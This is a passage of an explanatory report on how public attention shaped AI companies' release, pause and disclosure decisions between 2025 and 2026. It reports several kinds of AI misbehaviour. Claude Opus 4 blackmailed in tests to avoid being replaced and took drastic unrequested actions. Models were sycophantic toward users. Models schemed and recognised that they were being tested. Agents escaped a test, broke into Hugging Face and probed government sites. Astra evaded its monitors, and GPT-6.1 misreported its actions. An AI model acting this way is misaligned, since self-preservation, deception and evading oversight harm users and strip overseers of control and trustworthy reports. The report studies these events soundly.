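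These reviews show that a tester who depends on a company's permission can criticise the company's evidence, methods and candour. They don't show that a tester could call a model too dangerous to use and keep its access, because METR agreed each time that the risk was low. Finding a model too dangerous could stop Anthropic from releasing it, which is a more serious consequence than the embarrassment caused by a complaint about a staff survey.

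UK AISI, a government institute, is in a somewhat better position because it doesn't need companies' money or free use of their models to survive. It published an account of Mythos 5 that embarrassed both Anthropic and itself. But it too has relied on companies for early versions of models and for versions without safeguards. Researchers who test only public products can say what they like about them as long as the company doesn't close their accounts, so the request that got the least response in 2024 still matters.

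## GPT-4o and Claude Opus 4, 2025: when attention works against caution or candour

In April 2025, ChatGPT users got OpenAI to withdraw an update that made the chatbot flatter them. In August, users got the company to bring back the same model, GPT-4o, which some of them loved for its warmth. Between these episodes, Anthropic published an unusually frank system card for Claude Opus 4, and many people attacked the company for what it had disclosed. Public attention can push a company towards caution or away from it, and can make it harder for a company to be honest.

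### The flattering update

OpenAI began rolling out an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, on 24 April 2025 and finished the next day. Users soon noticed that the chatbot praised almost anything they wrote, and posted examples to mock it. VentureBeat (2025) reported that the chatbot even supported delusions and destructive ideas. Researchers call this fault sycophancy, a model's tendency to tell people what they want to hear.

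According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company watched usage and feedback for two days, and by Sunday it was clear that something was wrong. Late that night it changed the model's standing instructions. On Monday 28 April it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

Users' reactions were almost certainly the main reason OpenAI reversed the GPT‑4o update three days after finishing it, since no law, rival or scheduled release explains the decision. The effect of the public mockery is harder to judge, because OpenAI was also receiving private ratings and watching its own data. In its first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI thanked "everyone who's spoken up about this".

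### Why OpenAI's tests missed it

Users had also helped cause the problem. In the last stage of training, OpenAI scores a model's answers and adjusts the model to produce more answers like those that score well. For this update, it added a score based on ChatGPT users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. People sometimes prefer agreeable answers, and OpenAI thought the new score had weakened the effect of the main one, which had been limiting flattery.

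The update did well in OpenAI's automated tests, and the small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. Some of the company's expert testers sensed that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but they were more concerned about its tone and style and did not specifically report flattery. OpenAI had discussed the risk of sycophancy for some time but had not included it in its launch tests. It released the update on the basis of the users' approval, despite the testers' unease, and later described this as "the wrong call".

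Demanding a system card would not have helped catch the problem. OpenAI publishes cards for big launches, and it considered this update too minor even to announce. The safety tests that could block a launch mostly checked whether malicious users could do harm with the model, not whether it was bad for ordinary users.

On 2 May OpenAI promised several changes:

- It would treat problems with a model's behaviour, including deception and personality, as reasons to block a launch, even if user trials looked good.
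- It would test for sycophancy before launches and give more weight to its expert testers' impressions.
- It would sometimes let volunteers try a model early.
- It would announce even subtle updates and explain their known limitations.

These promises address the fault directly, but only OpenAI would judge whether it had kept them. Willison (2025), who had called the company's first explanation "relatively thin", was delighted with the second. Criticism like his may have encouraged OpenAI to write more, but companies often follow a quick statement with a fuller one anyway.

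OpenAI kept at least the promise about testing. Its August system card for GPT-5 has a section on sycophancy that refers to the GPT-4o episode. OpenAI reported that GPT-5's main model scored about a third as high for sycophancy as the latest GPT-4o. In October it said it would add emotional reliance to its standard safety tests. By then the parents of a teenager who had killed himself had sued the company, so public complaints were no longer the only pressure on it.

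Anthropic's system cards also report on flattery, but the GPT-4o episode explains less of that reporting, because the Claude Opus 4 card repeated tests that Anthropic's researchers had published in 2023. The card came out less than a month after the episode. In June 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude Sonnet 5 was markedly less sycophantic than Sonnet 4.6.

### GPT-4o's removal and return

OpenAI launched GPT-5 on 7 August 2025 and removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT. Techzine's *OpenAI to kill off GPT-4o, along with other legacy models* reports that the company reversed the decision within 24 hours because so many paying customers asked it to. The Decoder's *OpenAI is retiring GPT-4o and three other legacy models tomorrow* (2026) says some users had grown attached to the model, which was known for its people-pleasing responses.

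In May, OpenAI listed emotional over-reliance among the safety concerns that flattery raises, and promised to take great care with people's use of ChatGPT for personal advice. Three months later, it restored a model that some people wanted back because they were attached to it.

OpenAI had some defence for restoring GPT-4o. It did not bring back the April update, and it had presented GPT-5 as a better product rather than as a cure for dependence, so it wasn't abandoning a safety measure. Losing the model overnight could also have hurt the people who depended on it most. But OpenAI restored it only for paying subscribers, though free users could be just as attached, which suggests the company was more worried about losing customers than about users' distress.

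OpenAI (2026) announced on 29 January that it would retire GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February. It said some subscribers had needed more time to move tasks such as brainstorming to other models, and only 0.1% of users still chose GPT-4o each day. That figure understates the model's popularity, because most users were on the free version and could not choose it. Based on the 500 million weekly users OpenAI had reported in April 2025, 0.1% would be 500,000 people.

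Users were upset again, and some tried to recreate the model, as Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) described in *Panicked about losing GPT-4o, some ChatGPT users are building DIY versions*. This time OpenAI did not give in. OpenAI's *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models* confirms that the model left ChatGPT on schedule, though developers could still pay for access. The company had given two weeks' notice and by then had newer models it thought could replace GPT-4o.

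The protest may have had a more lasting effect on those newer models. OpenAI said the feedback "directly shaped" GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, and it gave users controls for how warm and enthusiastic ChatGPT sounds. A model can be warm without flattering users, but a company that adjusts its models to please their most attached users could easily end up making them flattering again.

### What Anthropic disclosed about Claude Opus 4

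Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 on 22 May 2025. Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) was about 120 pages long and included, for the first time, a detailed assessment of whether the model might pursue aims its developers did not intend. Three of its findings attracted most of the attention.

The best-known finding came from a test in which the model worked as an assistant at an invented company. It read emails implying that a new AI system would soon replace it and that the engineer responsible was having an affair. Anthropic instructed it to consider the long-term consequences of its actions for its goals. The model often threatened to reveal the affair, doing so in 84% of trials even when the emails suggested that its replacement shared its values. Anthropic designed the test to leave the model only two options, blackmail or accepting its replacement. When the model had other ways to argue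 for its survival, such as emailing pleas to managers, it strongly preferred them.

Anthropic also found that Claude Opus 4 might report its users. In one test, where its instructions told it to "act boldly in service of your values", it discovered that a fictional drug company planned to hide deaths in a clinical trial and emailed regulators and a news organisation. Earlier models had done similar things. In one set of automated tests, Anthropic counted 58 cases of surprising, drastic action by Claude Opus 4, compared with 45 by Claude Sonnet 3.7.

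The third finding came from Apollo Research, which tested an early version of Claude Opus 4. That version schemed and deceived so often that Apollo advised against using it, even inside Anthropic. Anthropic thought this was largely because the early version obeyed harmful instructions too readily, a fault the company later reduced. It also admitted that it had accidentally left out training data meant to prevent that fault.

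Anthropic did not have Apollo repeat its tests on the final model. Similar tests of its own led it to believe that the model now behaved roughly like others on the market. This was a weakness, because an outside group had reported that the early version was dangerous and readers had only Anthropic's word that the final one was safer. thezvi praised the card in *Claude 4 You* but wanted Apollo to test again, though much of the public anger was about something else.

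### The headlines and the anger

Many headlines, such as Axios' *Anthropic's new AI model shows ability to deceive and blackmail* (2025), were accurate but left out the conditions of the test. Fortune (2025) gave Anthropic some credit for launching its models with a full safety report when Google and OpenAI had faced criticism for late or missing ones.

The angriest reaction followed a post on X by Sam Bowman, an Anthropic safety researcher. He wrote that if the model thought a user was doing something "egregiously immoral", it would contact the press or regulators, or try to lock the user out. He had left out the unusual instructions and tools involved, so it sounded as though this could happen to any customer. Bowman rewrote the post and then deleted it, saying that people were quoting it out of context and that the behaviour was "not possible in normal usage".

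VentureBeat called the behaviour "ratting" and at first described it as a feature, but later corrected that description. Austen Allred, who runs a coding school, posted a message asking whether Anthropic's staff had lost their minds. According to thezvi, the post had 1.1 million views before Allred deleted it. Ben Hyak, a software entrepreneur, said he would never give the model access to his computer. Some of the critics worked for Anthropic's competitors.

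Other companies' models could behave in much the same way. Theo, a software developer who disliked Anthropic, reproduced the behaviour in OpenAI's o4-mini in 15 minutes, and then in one of xAI's models. But people knew about Anthropic's model because Anthropic had told them. One user quoted by thezvi accepted that OpenAI might be doing the same, but decided to avoid Anthropic because "I only KNOW about Anthropic".

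### The case against punishing candour

Several commentators thought this reaction would lead companies to publish less. Ethan Mollick, a professor who writes about AI, predicted that more labs would hide their results. Neel Nanda, a researcher at Google DeepMind, said that Anthropic's disclosures helped researchers at other companies make their own models safer.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a prominent critic of all companies building advanced AI, gave the fullest version of the argument. He wrote that nobody knew how to train the behaviour away completely, so anger could not make Anthropic's models better, but it could make Anthropic stop reporting what it found. He expected people would be less likely to hear about such results next time. He suggested critics should instead ask why OpenAI had reported nothing similar, since that would encourage OpenAI to look harder. He thought it would be fair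 to blame a company for bad results if a government inspector had found them, because the company could not respond by keeping quiet.

Goldman (2025), in *When an AI model misbehaves, the public deserves to know*, worried that other companies would become less forthcoming after seeing the backlash against Anthropic. But her examples of late or missing cards at Google and OpenAI predate the backlash, so it can't have caused them.

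### What Anthropic published afterwards

Anthropic continued to publish research on blackmail, releasing a larger study in June 2025 that covered 16 models from several developers. Nolan (2025), in *Leading AI models show up to 96% blackmail rate*, reported that OpenAI's and Google's systems also frequently resorted to blackmail. The study was useful research, but it also helped Anthropic, because the next headlines were about its rivals as well.

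Anthropic also disclosed in its card for Claude Sonnet 4.5 that the model often recognised when someone was testing it, which gave readers a reason to doubt the good safety results in the same card. Nolan (2025) described the disclosure that October in *‘I think you’re testing me’*.

The disclosures continued in 2026, in cards often longer than the one for Claude Opus 4. In April Anthropic published a card for Claude Mythos Preview even though it had decided not to release the model generally. In June Anthropic acknowledged that Claude Mythos 5 needed improvement in some areas of child safety. That summer Anthropic (2026) published new simulations in which it looked for harmful behaviour in its own models and those of five other developers.

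These publications are evidence against the prediction that Anthropic would report less. But without the backlash, Anthropic might have published even more, and its staff might have felt freer to discuss results informally, as Bowman had. METR's 2026 review of Anthropic's monitoring also showed that the company was not always candid.

Anthropic also had unusual reasons to keep publishing. Before the launch, Michael Gerstenhaber, an Anthropic product manager, had told Goldman that the company shared its safety standards to put pressure on other laboratories. Its business didn't visibly suffer, either. Anthropic said its annualised revenue grew from about $1 billion at the start of 2025 to more than $5 billion by August. If bad headlines do a company little harm, publishing a full card can be the better choice, as in the earlier worked example. California's reporting law also applied from January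 2026.

The effect on other companies is harder to measure, because outsiders can't count the tests a company decides not to run. OpenAI still exchanged safety tests with Anthropic that summer, so it was still willing to report bad behaviour. But a company less committed to openness might have learned that it is safer not to test its models for blackmail.

### Why complaints about products work faster

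Companies have generally fixed products much sooner than they have published missing documents. For example, Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic had secretly limited how well Claude Fable 5 would help with AI research. Researchers and developers objected within hours of the model's release in June 2026, and Anthropic backed down by the next day.

| What people objected to | What the company did | Time taken |
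|---|---|---|
| Flattering GPT-4o update, April 2025 | Began to withdraw it | 3 days after the rollout ended |
| Removal of GPT-4o, August 2025 | Restored it for subscribers | Within 1 day |
| Hidden limit in Claude Fable 5, June 2026 | Retreated from the policy | About 1 day |
| No card for Gemini 2.5 Pro, March 2025 | Published a short card | 22 days |
| No card for Grok 4, July 2025 | Published its first card | 42 days |

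The company eventually acted in all of these cases, and companies ignore many other user complaints. Still, there are good reasons for the difference in speed.

Anyone could ask ChatGPT about a bad idea and post the reply, so users did not need experts to tell them that something was wrong. OpenAI staff were also already monitoring ratings and usage, and unhappy subscribers could cancel. Far fewer people notice a missing system card. Nathan Lambert, an AI researcher quoted by Goldman, described the people who need such information as "a minority in the world".

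The remedies also differ. OpenAI could end both GPT-4o disputes by switching back to software it already had, but a company without a system card may still have to run the tests, and the results may be unfavourable. Users can check for themselves whether a chatbot has stopped flattering them, while readers of a system card usually have to trust the company's account of its tests.

This kind of pressure works only on faults that users notice and dislike. People mocked the April update because its flattery was crude, but a subtler version might have earned more thumbs-up ratings and no complaints. Someone who depends emotionally on a chatbot may defend the behaviour that causes the dependence. Even the crude version had passed OpenAI's small trial, because the people who tried it liked it.

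## Restricted, delayed and cancelled releases in 2026

Public pressure can only have caused a release decision if people knew enough to complain before the company made it. ChatGPT's users could see that GPT-4o was flattering them, but not most of the faults behind the biggest release decisions of 2026, because those decisions often concerned models that few outsiders had tried.

| Date in 2026 | Decision | What was already public |
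|---|---|---|
| 7 April | Anthropic gives Claude Mythos Preview only to selected organisations | A leaked draft describing the model and a cautious release |
| 12 June | The US government bars foreigners from using Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | Anthropic's launch three days earlier and its warnings about the models' abilities |
| 26 June | OpenAI limits GPT-5.6 to about 20 partners | News the day before of the government's request |
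| July | OpenAI pauses some training for two weeks | The break-in at Hugging Face |
| 7 August | OpenAI slows its work on Astra | The break-in, which OpenAI had disclosed 17 days earlier |
| 25 September | OpenAI pauses training again | Its disclosure, hours earlier, about agents on government websites |
| 28 September | OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra | Both sets of incidents, but not the model's test results |

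### Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic planned a cautious release before the public knew that Claude Mythos Preview existed. On 26 March, Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic acknowledges testing new AI model representing ‘step change’ in capabilities* that the company had accidentally left a draft announcement where anyone could find it. In the draft, Anthropic warned of serious cybersecurity risks and proposed giving the model first to organisations that could use it to strengthen their own software. It also said the model was expensive to run and not ready for general release.

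On 7 April Anthropic did roughly what the draft had proposed. Its *Project Glasswing* lists eleven partners, including Apple, Google and Microsoft, and mentions more than 40 other organisations with access to Mythos Preview. Anthropic explained in the model's system card that it could find and exploit unknown flaws in major operating systems and web browsers without human help. Both attackers and defenders could use this ability.

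The card also shows that Anthropic was worried well before the leak. Before staff began using the model widely on 24 February, the company held a 24-hour internal review, the first time it had done so before wide internal use of a new model. According to the card, Anthropic's safety framework did not require it to restrict the model, so the most likely reasons are its test results and its staff's beliefs. Public pressure can't explain the basic plan, but the leak may have made Anthropic a little firmer, since the draft described early access as a first stage and the card ruled out general release of this model.

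### The charge that caution was publicity

Some critics suspected Anthropic of seeking attention, as others had suspected OpenAI over GPT-2 in 2019. *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries* said the caution might be justified but had "elements of a publicity stunt". Marcus quoted a sceptic in *What should we take from Anthropic’s (possibly) terrifying new report on Mythos?* who complained that Anthropic was advertising a powerful model that outsiders could not evaluate. Willison (2026) disagreed in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing—restricting Claude Mythos to security researchers—sounds necessary to me*, accepting that the software industry needed time to prepare.

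Outsiders had some opportunity to check Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities. The AI Security Institute's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reported a significant improvement on multi-step simulated attacks. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) combined about 15 cybersecurity tests and put the model roughly seven months ahead of the earlier trend, with a plausible range of three to 13 months. Most of these tests measure how well a model can exploit a weakness that someone has already found.

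Epoch AI was less sure that Mythos Preview was much better at finding software flaws. Across 21 organisations, the number of serious flaws on record was 142% above its 2025 level in April and 262% above it in May. But the organisations were also spending far more to find them, helped by up to $100 million in free use of the model. When the maintainers of curl, a heavily checked piece of software, used Mythos Preview, it found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms.

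Anthropic had therefore not invented the danger, although some of its claims were stronger than the public evidence. It could still have wanted the publicity. Restricting a model that was expensive to run also saved computing power, and the partners included large companies that might become bigger customers. But Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* cited a report that some of Anthropic's investors wanted its chief executive, Dario Amodei, to talk less about AI's dangers, so they evidently did not think the warnings were good for business. If publicity was part of the motive, Anthropic was seeking attention rather than giving in to it.

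### Two government interventions in June

On 9 June, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, a version of the model with safeguards for general use, and the more restricted Mythos 5. Three days later, the Commerce Department barred the company from giving any foreigner, including its own foreign employees, access to either model. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models*, reported that the order arrived that afternoon and that the company disabled both models for everyone that night.

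The letter gave no details. Anthropic said officials told it they had acted after learning of a way around Fable 5's safeguards. The company thought the technique was narrow and would also work on rival models that the government had not acted against. At a congressional hearing, an official in charge of export controls confirmed that other agencies had not reviewed the order, S&P Global (2026) reported. He said the rules did not require a review.

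Politics may also have played a part. In February, President Donald Trump had told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's models after the company sought limits on their use in surveillance and autonomous weapons. Some observers told Kahn or wrote publicly that the later order looked like further punishment. Others blamed Anthropic's own warnings. The security researcher Peter Girnus wrote that a company that describes its product "as a munition in every press release" should expect a government to believe it.

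If Girnus was right, Anthropic's candour about the danger gave officials a reason to take its product off the market. Publicity would then have influenced a release, though not in the way critics of AI companies usually hope, and the result would have been worse for the company than the angry headlines about Claude Opus 4.

The government withdrew the order on 30 June. According to Nextgov's *US to lift export controls on key Anthropic models* (2026), Anthropic had agreed to steps to make Fable 5's hacking abilities harder to misuse. Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* quoted the commerce secretary, who cited a new evaluation of the risk that the models would fall into the wrong hands.

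By then the government had also asked OpenAI to limit its next model release. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) described the request on 25 June as the first of its kind to an American AI company before a launch. OpenAI began a limited release of GPT-5.6 the next day. Quartz (2026) reported that the release would start with 20 partners and that, according to Sam Altman, officials were approving access "customer by customer".

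Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI called its cooperation voluntary, but the government had just forced a rival's models offline. *OpenAI Has New AI Models. Here’s Why You Can’t Use Them* quoted OpenAI's objection to letting this process become "the long-term default". OpenAI released GPT-5.6 broadly on 9 July, according to Axios' *OpenAI releases GPT-5.6 and ChatGPT Work tool* (2026), 13 days after the limited release.

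The government was clearly the main cause in both cases, because the companies said they would have preferred to do something else. Public alarm about AI and hacking may have made officials more willing to act, but there had been no prominent campaign to withdraw Fable 5 or delay GPT-5.6.

### Hugging Face and the first pause

On 21 July OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped from a controlled test and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data for other developers. The models had also broken into four other services. *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (Forlini, 2026) reported that OpenAI's agents had been communicating with one another for months without the company's knowledge.

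OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published on 18 August, describes what the company did after the incident. It "immediately" stopped running advanced models on research systems where they could execute code or use tools that reached the internet. It also paused reinforcement learning (training in which a model learns from scores on its attempts) for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. Its largest planned training run was still on hold when the post came out.

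If "immediately" is accurate, OpenAI took the first step before outsiders had much time to demand it. Criticism could have influenced the two-week pause, which came after the disclosure. But the company had also just learned that it could lose track of its own models, which would have been reason enough to pause. OpenAI told reporters that its new safeguards were "not a direct reaction to Hugging Face specifically". That is hard to reconcile with its own post, which names the incident as one of two developments that made the work more urgent.

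Staff were worried too. Axios quoted Dan Shipper, who runs the software company Every, as saying that researchers felt "a lot of real concern internally" because the problem was older and more widespread than they had first thought. The consultancy SmarterX counted more than 1,300 employees of AI laboratories who had signed *Pacing the Frontier*, a statement in favour of slowing down. Forlini noticed that OpenAI had also started using the word "pacing". Public and internal pressure are hard to separate here because the people who signed publicly worked at the companies they were trying to influence.

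OpenAI estimated that monitoring its models under the new safeguards took roughly 20% as much computing power as running them. On 18 August it still had not published its full technical account of the break-in, and Forlini pointed out that outsiders could not judge the safeguards without it.

### The delay and release of GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI announced on 7 August that an unreleased model, Astra, might have "critical" hacking abilities. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that the company's safety framework, which dates from 2023, required it to slow development until it had suitable safeguards. OpenAI told the White House about the delay, but an official said that it had done so voluntarily.

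OpenAI had written the rule three years earlier, which is good evidence that the break-in alone did not cause the delay, and Astra had not been involved in the break-in. But OpenAI had some discretion in applying the rule, because its tests showed only that Astra might be over the limit. Companies had also found such rules easy to weaken, as Anthropic did that February with its promise to pause. Abandoning the rule less than three weeks after the Hugging Face disclosure would have been much more embarrassing for OpenAI than doing so at another time. Public attention may have mattered most by making an existing promise harder to break.

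OpenAI released the model as GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, 27 days after announcing the delay. OpenAI had not previously given a release date, so outsiders can't tell how long the delay was. It first gave access to a limited group of organisations and planned to add paying ChatGPT users within days, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts*. It kept the model's strongest hacking abilities for a small group of trusted testers. Semafor's *OpenAI begins phased rollout of GPT-6 Astra model* (2026) compared this with Anthropic's restriction of Mythos, which suggests that Anthropic's example may have influenced OpenAI's choice.

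OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) confirmed that Astra had reached the critical level for hacking. In a simulation of more than 54,000 of the company's own programming tasks, monitors flagged Astra for serious misbehaviour about half as often as they flagged GPT-5.6 Sol. But Astra was harder to monitor than Sol. It sometimes evaded the company's monitors when testers told it to, partly because it could control what it wrote in its reasoning.

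Axios noted that people had been arguing about this problem for days before the launch. On launch day, two American lawmakers introduced a bill to pause AI development, which Semafor called largely symbolic. Public alarm did not persuade OpenAI to wait longer before releasing Astra. The company evidently thought that safeguards and limited access were a sufficient answer to the danger.

Anthropic is an imperfect comparison. In August it said it did not need to slow down, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring*. About two weeks later, it revealed it had paused training unreleased models for several weeks. *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* (Nolan, 2026) connected the pause with two incidents from late July. Both companies had dangerous incidents and faced the same public alarm, so their pauses don't show whether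 the incidents or the alarm mattered more. A company that faced the alarm without an incident of its own would be a better test.

### Agents on government websites

On Friday 25 September, OpenAI disclosed that it was reviewing several incidents from the summer in which its agents had searched federal government websites and done things nobody had asked them to do. Condon (2026), in *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*, reported that one agent took freely available information from the Securities and Exchange Commission, the financial regulator, and posted it elsewhere online. OpenAI did not appear to have exposed any private information, but it warned the agencies.

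Transluce, an outside evaluator, made a more serious allegation, that agents that appeared to come from OpenAI had tried and failed to hack into a Department of Education website. OpenAI had not confirmed this, and the department said it had found no sign of any effect on its website or databases.

Transluce's finding shows that outsiders can sometimes detect what a company's models do in the world without the company's help. It is less clear whether the finding influenced OpenAI. If Transluce told OpenAI about it before the 25th, that may have prompted or hurried the disclosure. But OpenAI had already set up a procedure for reporting such incidents and had published six other reports, so it might have disclosed these incidents anyway. Dated messages between the two organisations would probably settle this.

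A few hours after disclosing the incidents, OpenAI paused training of its latest models for the second time in three months. It said it would resume "only when we are confident that we have additional safeguards". A few hours is too short for a public outcry to build and change a company's plans, so OpenAI probably decided on the pause before or alongside the disclosure, either because the incidents worried it or because it expected an outcry.

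### The cancellation of GPT-6.1 Astra

On Monday 28 September, the *Wall Street Journal* reported that OpenAI had dropped GPT-6.1 Astra. The company had planned to release it in October, according to The Irish Times' *OpenAI scraps release of new AI model over safety concerns* (2026). Gangwar's *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* (2026) said the model was supposed to be much better than GPT-6 Astra at working without human help. Beaumont's *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* (2026) called the decision a delay, while Moon's *OpenAI reportedly cancels GPT-6.1 Astra's release over deceptive behavior* (2026) and several other outlets called it a cancellation.

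Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said that GPT-6.1 "didn't quite meet the bar". The model had become more persistent, which OpenAI had to weigh against the model's unauthorised behaviour. Kanchwala (2026), in *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor': OpenAI Scraps GPT-6.1 Astra Launch Over Safety Concerns*, reported that it had done worse than its predecessor on two evaluations, one of whether it stayed within what a user had authorised and one of whether it reported its own actions accurately. One News Page's *OpenAI Cancels GPT-6.1 Astra Release Over Safety Concerns* (2026), summarising the *Journal*, said that the model had also tried to use outside tools despite recognising that this was unsafe.

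OpenAI's other releases support its explanation. It released GPT-6 Astra in early September, when people were already alarmed, and GPT-6 Sol and Luna in the week before the cancellation. If it had been withholding models mainly to calm the public, it would have had a reason to withhold those too. OpenAI said the model it did withhold had become worse in two ways, both of which closely matched the recent incidents.

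But "didn't quite meet the bar" suggests a close decision, and outside pressure is most likely to matter in close decisions. A bad result did not automatically stop a release at OpenAI. GPT-6 Astra was harder to monitor than its predecessor, but the company judged that its improvements outweighed this. When OpenAI made a similar judgement about GPT-6.1, it may already have been dealing with the government-website incidents and preparing for questions about them.

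The Hugging Face incident could also have influenced the cancellation by leading OpenAI to raise its standards. In August OpenAI said that it now required stronger evidence of good behaviour throughout training. A model with the same scores might have passed in June. If so, Jain's explanation that the scores were disappointing would be true but incomplete, because the summer's events had helped to raise the standard they were judged against.

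Altman's statements had made a release more awkward. He and Amodei had joined calls for slower development earlier in September. On 7 September, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote that "racing forward at all costs seems absurd" to anyone who understands the stakes (quoted in Willison, 2026). These statements may well have been sincere, but they would also have been easy to quote against OpenAI if it had released a model more deceptive than the last one.

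There is less reason to think the government forced the decision. OpenAI was due at the White House the next day for a meeting on AI safety, where it could expect questions about the incidents and a request for a pledge. But Trump had just said that the United States would not be "putting on brakes", so he was not asking for a slowdown. When officials asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 in June, the request became public before the model was released. A similar request about GPT-6.1 would probably have leaked too, and none has been reported, but that does not prove there was none. Lawmakers were pressing AI companies to slow down, but none had the power to stop this release.

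Competition would normally have pushed OpenAI to release GPT-6.1, but the company had less to lose than usual by cancelling because GPT-6 Astra had been out for less than four weeks and customers could keep using it. The training pause may also have left OpenAI with little choice, since it could not easily have corrected GPT-6.1 in time for October after it stopped training its latest models.

OpenAI may have had different reasons for announcing the cancellation than for cancelling the model. It could have dropped the model quietly, since few outsiders seem to have known it was coming. Announcing the cancellation on Monday gave the company a new example of restraint to cite on Tuesday, both in Washington and at its own developer conference. This timing doesn't mean the test results were a pretext, since a company can cancel a model for safety reasons and still choose a convenient moment to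 announce it.

### What evidence would separate the explanations

Independent experts welcomed the cancellation but could not check the reasons for it. In the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to news that Open AI has halted roll out*, Fazl Barez of the University of Oxford wanted independent oversight of such decisions, so they would not depend only on a company's voluntary process. Andrea Baronchelli of City St George's, University of London, noted that OpenAI had not released enough information to show how likely the model was to cause harm.

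OpenAI's internal records could answer most of the remaining questions:

| Evidence | Would favour the test results | Would favour outside pressure |
|---|---|---|
| Date of the decision | Before OpenAI began preparing its 25 September disclosure | After the disclosure, or during preparations for the White House meeting |
| The standard for release | OpenAI set it before testing GPT-6.1 | OpenAI tightened it after seeing the scores |
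| The two scores | Much worse than GPT-6 Astra's | Slightly worse, by an amount OpenAI had accepted before |
| Messages between decision-makers | Mostly about the model's behaviour | Mostly about headlines, lawmakers or the meeting |
| Later decisions | OpenAI withholds a similar model when few people are watching | OpenAI releases a similar model once attention fades |

The date is probably the most useful of these. If safety staff had recommended against the release in mid-September and managers had agreed, the government-website disclosures and the Washington meeting would have had little effect on the decision. The Hugging Face incident could still have influenced the standard, so the record would also need to include the date OpenAI set it.

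## Outside audits by pledge and by law, 2026

Six companies promised at the White House to have independent auditors check their safety controls, a day after the news that OpenAI had cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra. Nobody can fine them for breaking that promise. A California law already required large developers to follow the safety frameworks they publish, and a small watchdog group was using it to accuse OpenAI of breaking its own rules.

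### The accord's four steps

On 29 September 2026, President Donald Trump and the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities. Its other name is the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the term Trump told federal agencies that day to use instead of "artificial intelligence". Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes four layers of checks that each company should set up:

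- Internal controls monitor what a model can do, and whether it behaves as intended, during training and use. They cover cyberattacks and biological and chemical threats, and should keep models from hacking into other systems.
- An internal team checks that these controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
- An independent external auditor or evaluator assesses whether the controls work.
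- An independent committee of the board of directors receives reports from everyone involved and makes sure that the company fixes what they find.

The third step goes further than the 2023 White House commitments, in which companies promised outside tests of their models but not audits of their controls. The fourth step lets the auditor report to someone other than the managers whose work it reviews.

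The companies also agreed to meet regularly to develop safety standards. The accord leaves open the possibility of making the four steps law later.

### What public fear contributed

The link to public fear is unusually direct. Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard (2026), in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*, reported that the meeting was meant to address Americans' fears about AI. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, stressed the need to build public confidence, according to Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises*. Sam Altman told CNBC the same day that OpenAI wanted to make convincing safety cases "so that people don't have a bunch of anxiety". These remarks all suggest that public fear mattered, though public statements meant to reassure people are weaker evidence than a private email would be.

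Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* attributed the concern partly to the summer's hacking incidents and partly to AI developers' calls to slow down. These causes are hard to separate because the public learned about many of the incidents from the companies.

Public fear explains the accord's timing better than its contents. Scribner, Mills and Curi (2026) reported in *Trump, top AI leaders agree to voluntary "accord" on AI standards* that, according to Zuckerberg, the company leaders had drafted the principles themselves. Rugaber and colleagues noted that the companies were already taking some of these steps or had promised to. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI had taken part in METR's trial assessment earlier in the year. xAI and Nvidia had not, so they would have to change the most to follow the accord.

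Trump also said the executives had agreed to do more for communities that opposed new data centres, by supporting local schools or reducing energy costs. Residents can often delay a building project, which gives them bargaining power, but they have no comparable way to make a company hire a demanding auditor.

### What the accord leaves out

The White House announced no way of enforcing the accord. Trump called it "morally binding" and said that the companies would police each other. He also listed agencies that could deal with misuse of AI, including the Department of Justice and the FBI. Duball pointed out that Trump left out the Federal Trade Commission, which handles consumer protection.

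The accord also lacks standards for auditors. Avani Desai runs Schellman, a firm that sells this kind of assessment. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, argued that the companies had promised independent assessments without defining who was qualified to do them, what counted as independence or how to handle conflicts of interest. Two companies could both keep the promise with audits of very different quality. One might hire a firm that had helped design the controls under review, or have its auditor examine only the controls that worked best.

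Desai's firm would benefit from rules that favoured accredited auditors, but her criticism is sound. In Federal News Network's *I audit tech companies for a living* (2026), another auditor also asked for rules, arguing they would protect careful auditors from being undercut by careless ones. If the companies choose and pay their auditors, the firms that ask the fewest questions may well charge the least.

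It is also unclear what expertise the auditor needs. An accounting firm could confirm that a company's monitoring software ran every night, but might not know whether a model could fool it. A technical evaluator might have the opposite problem. Desai thinks a credible audit needs both kinds of knowledge.

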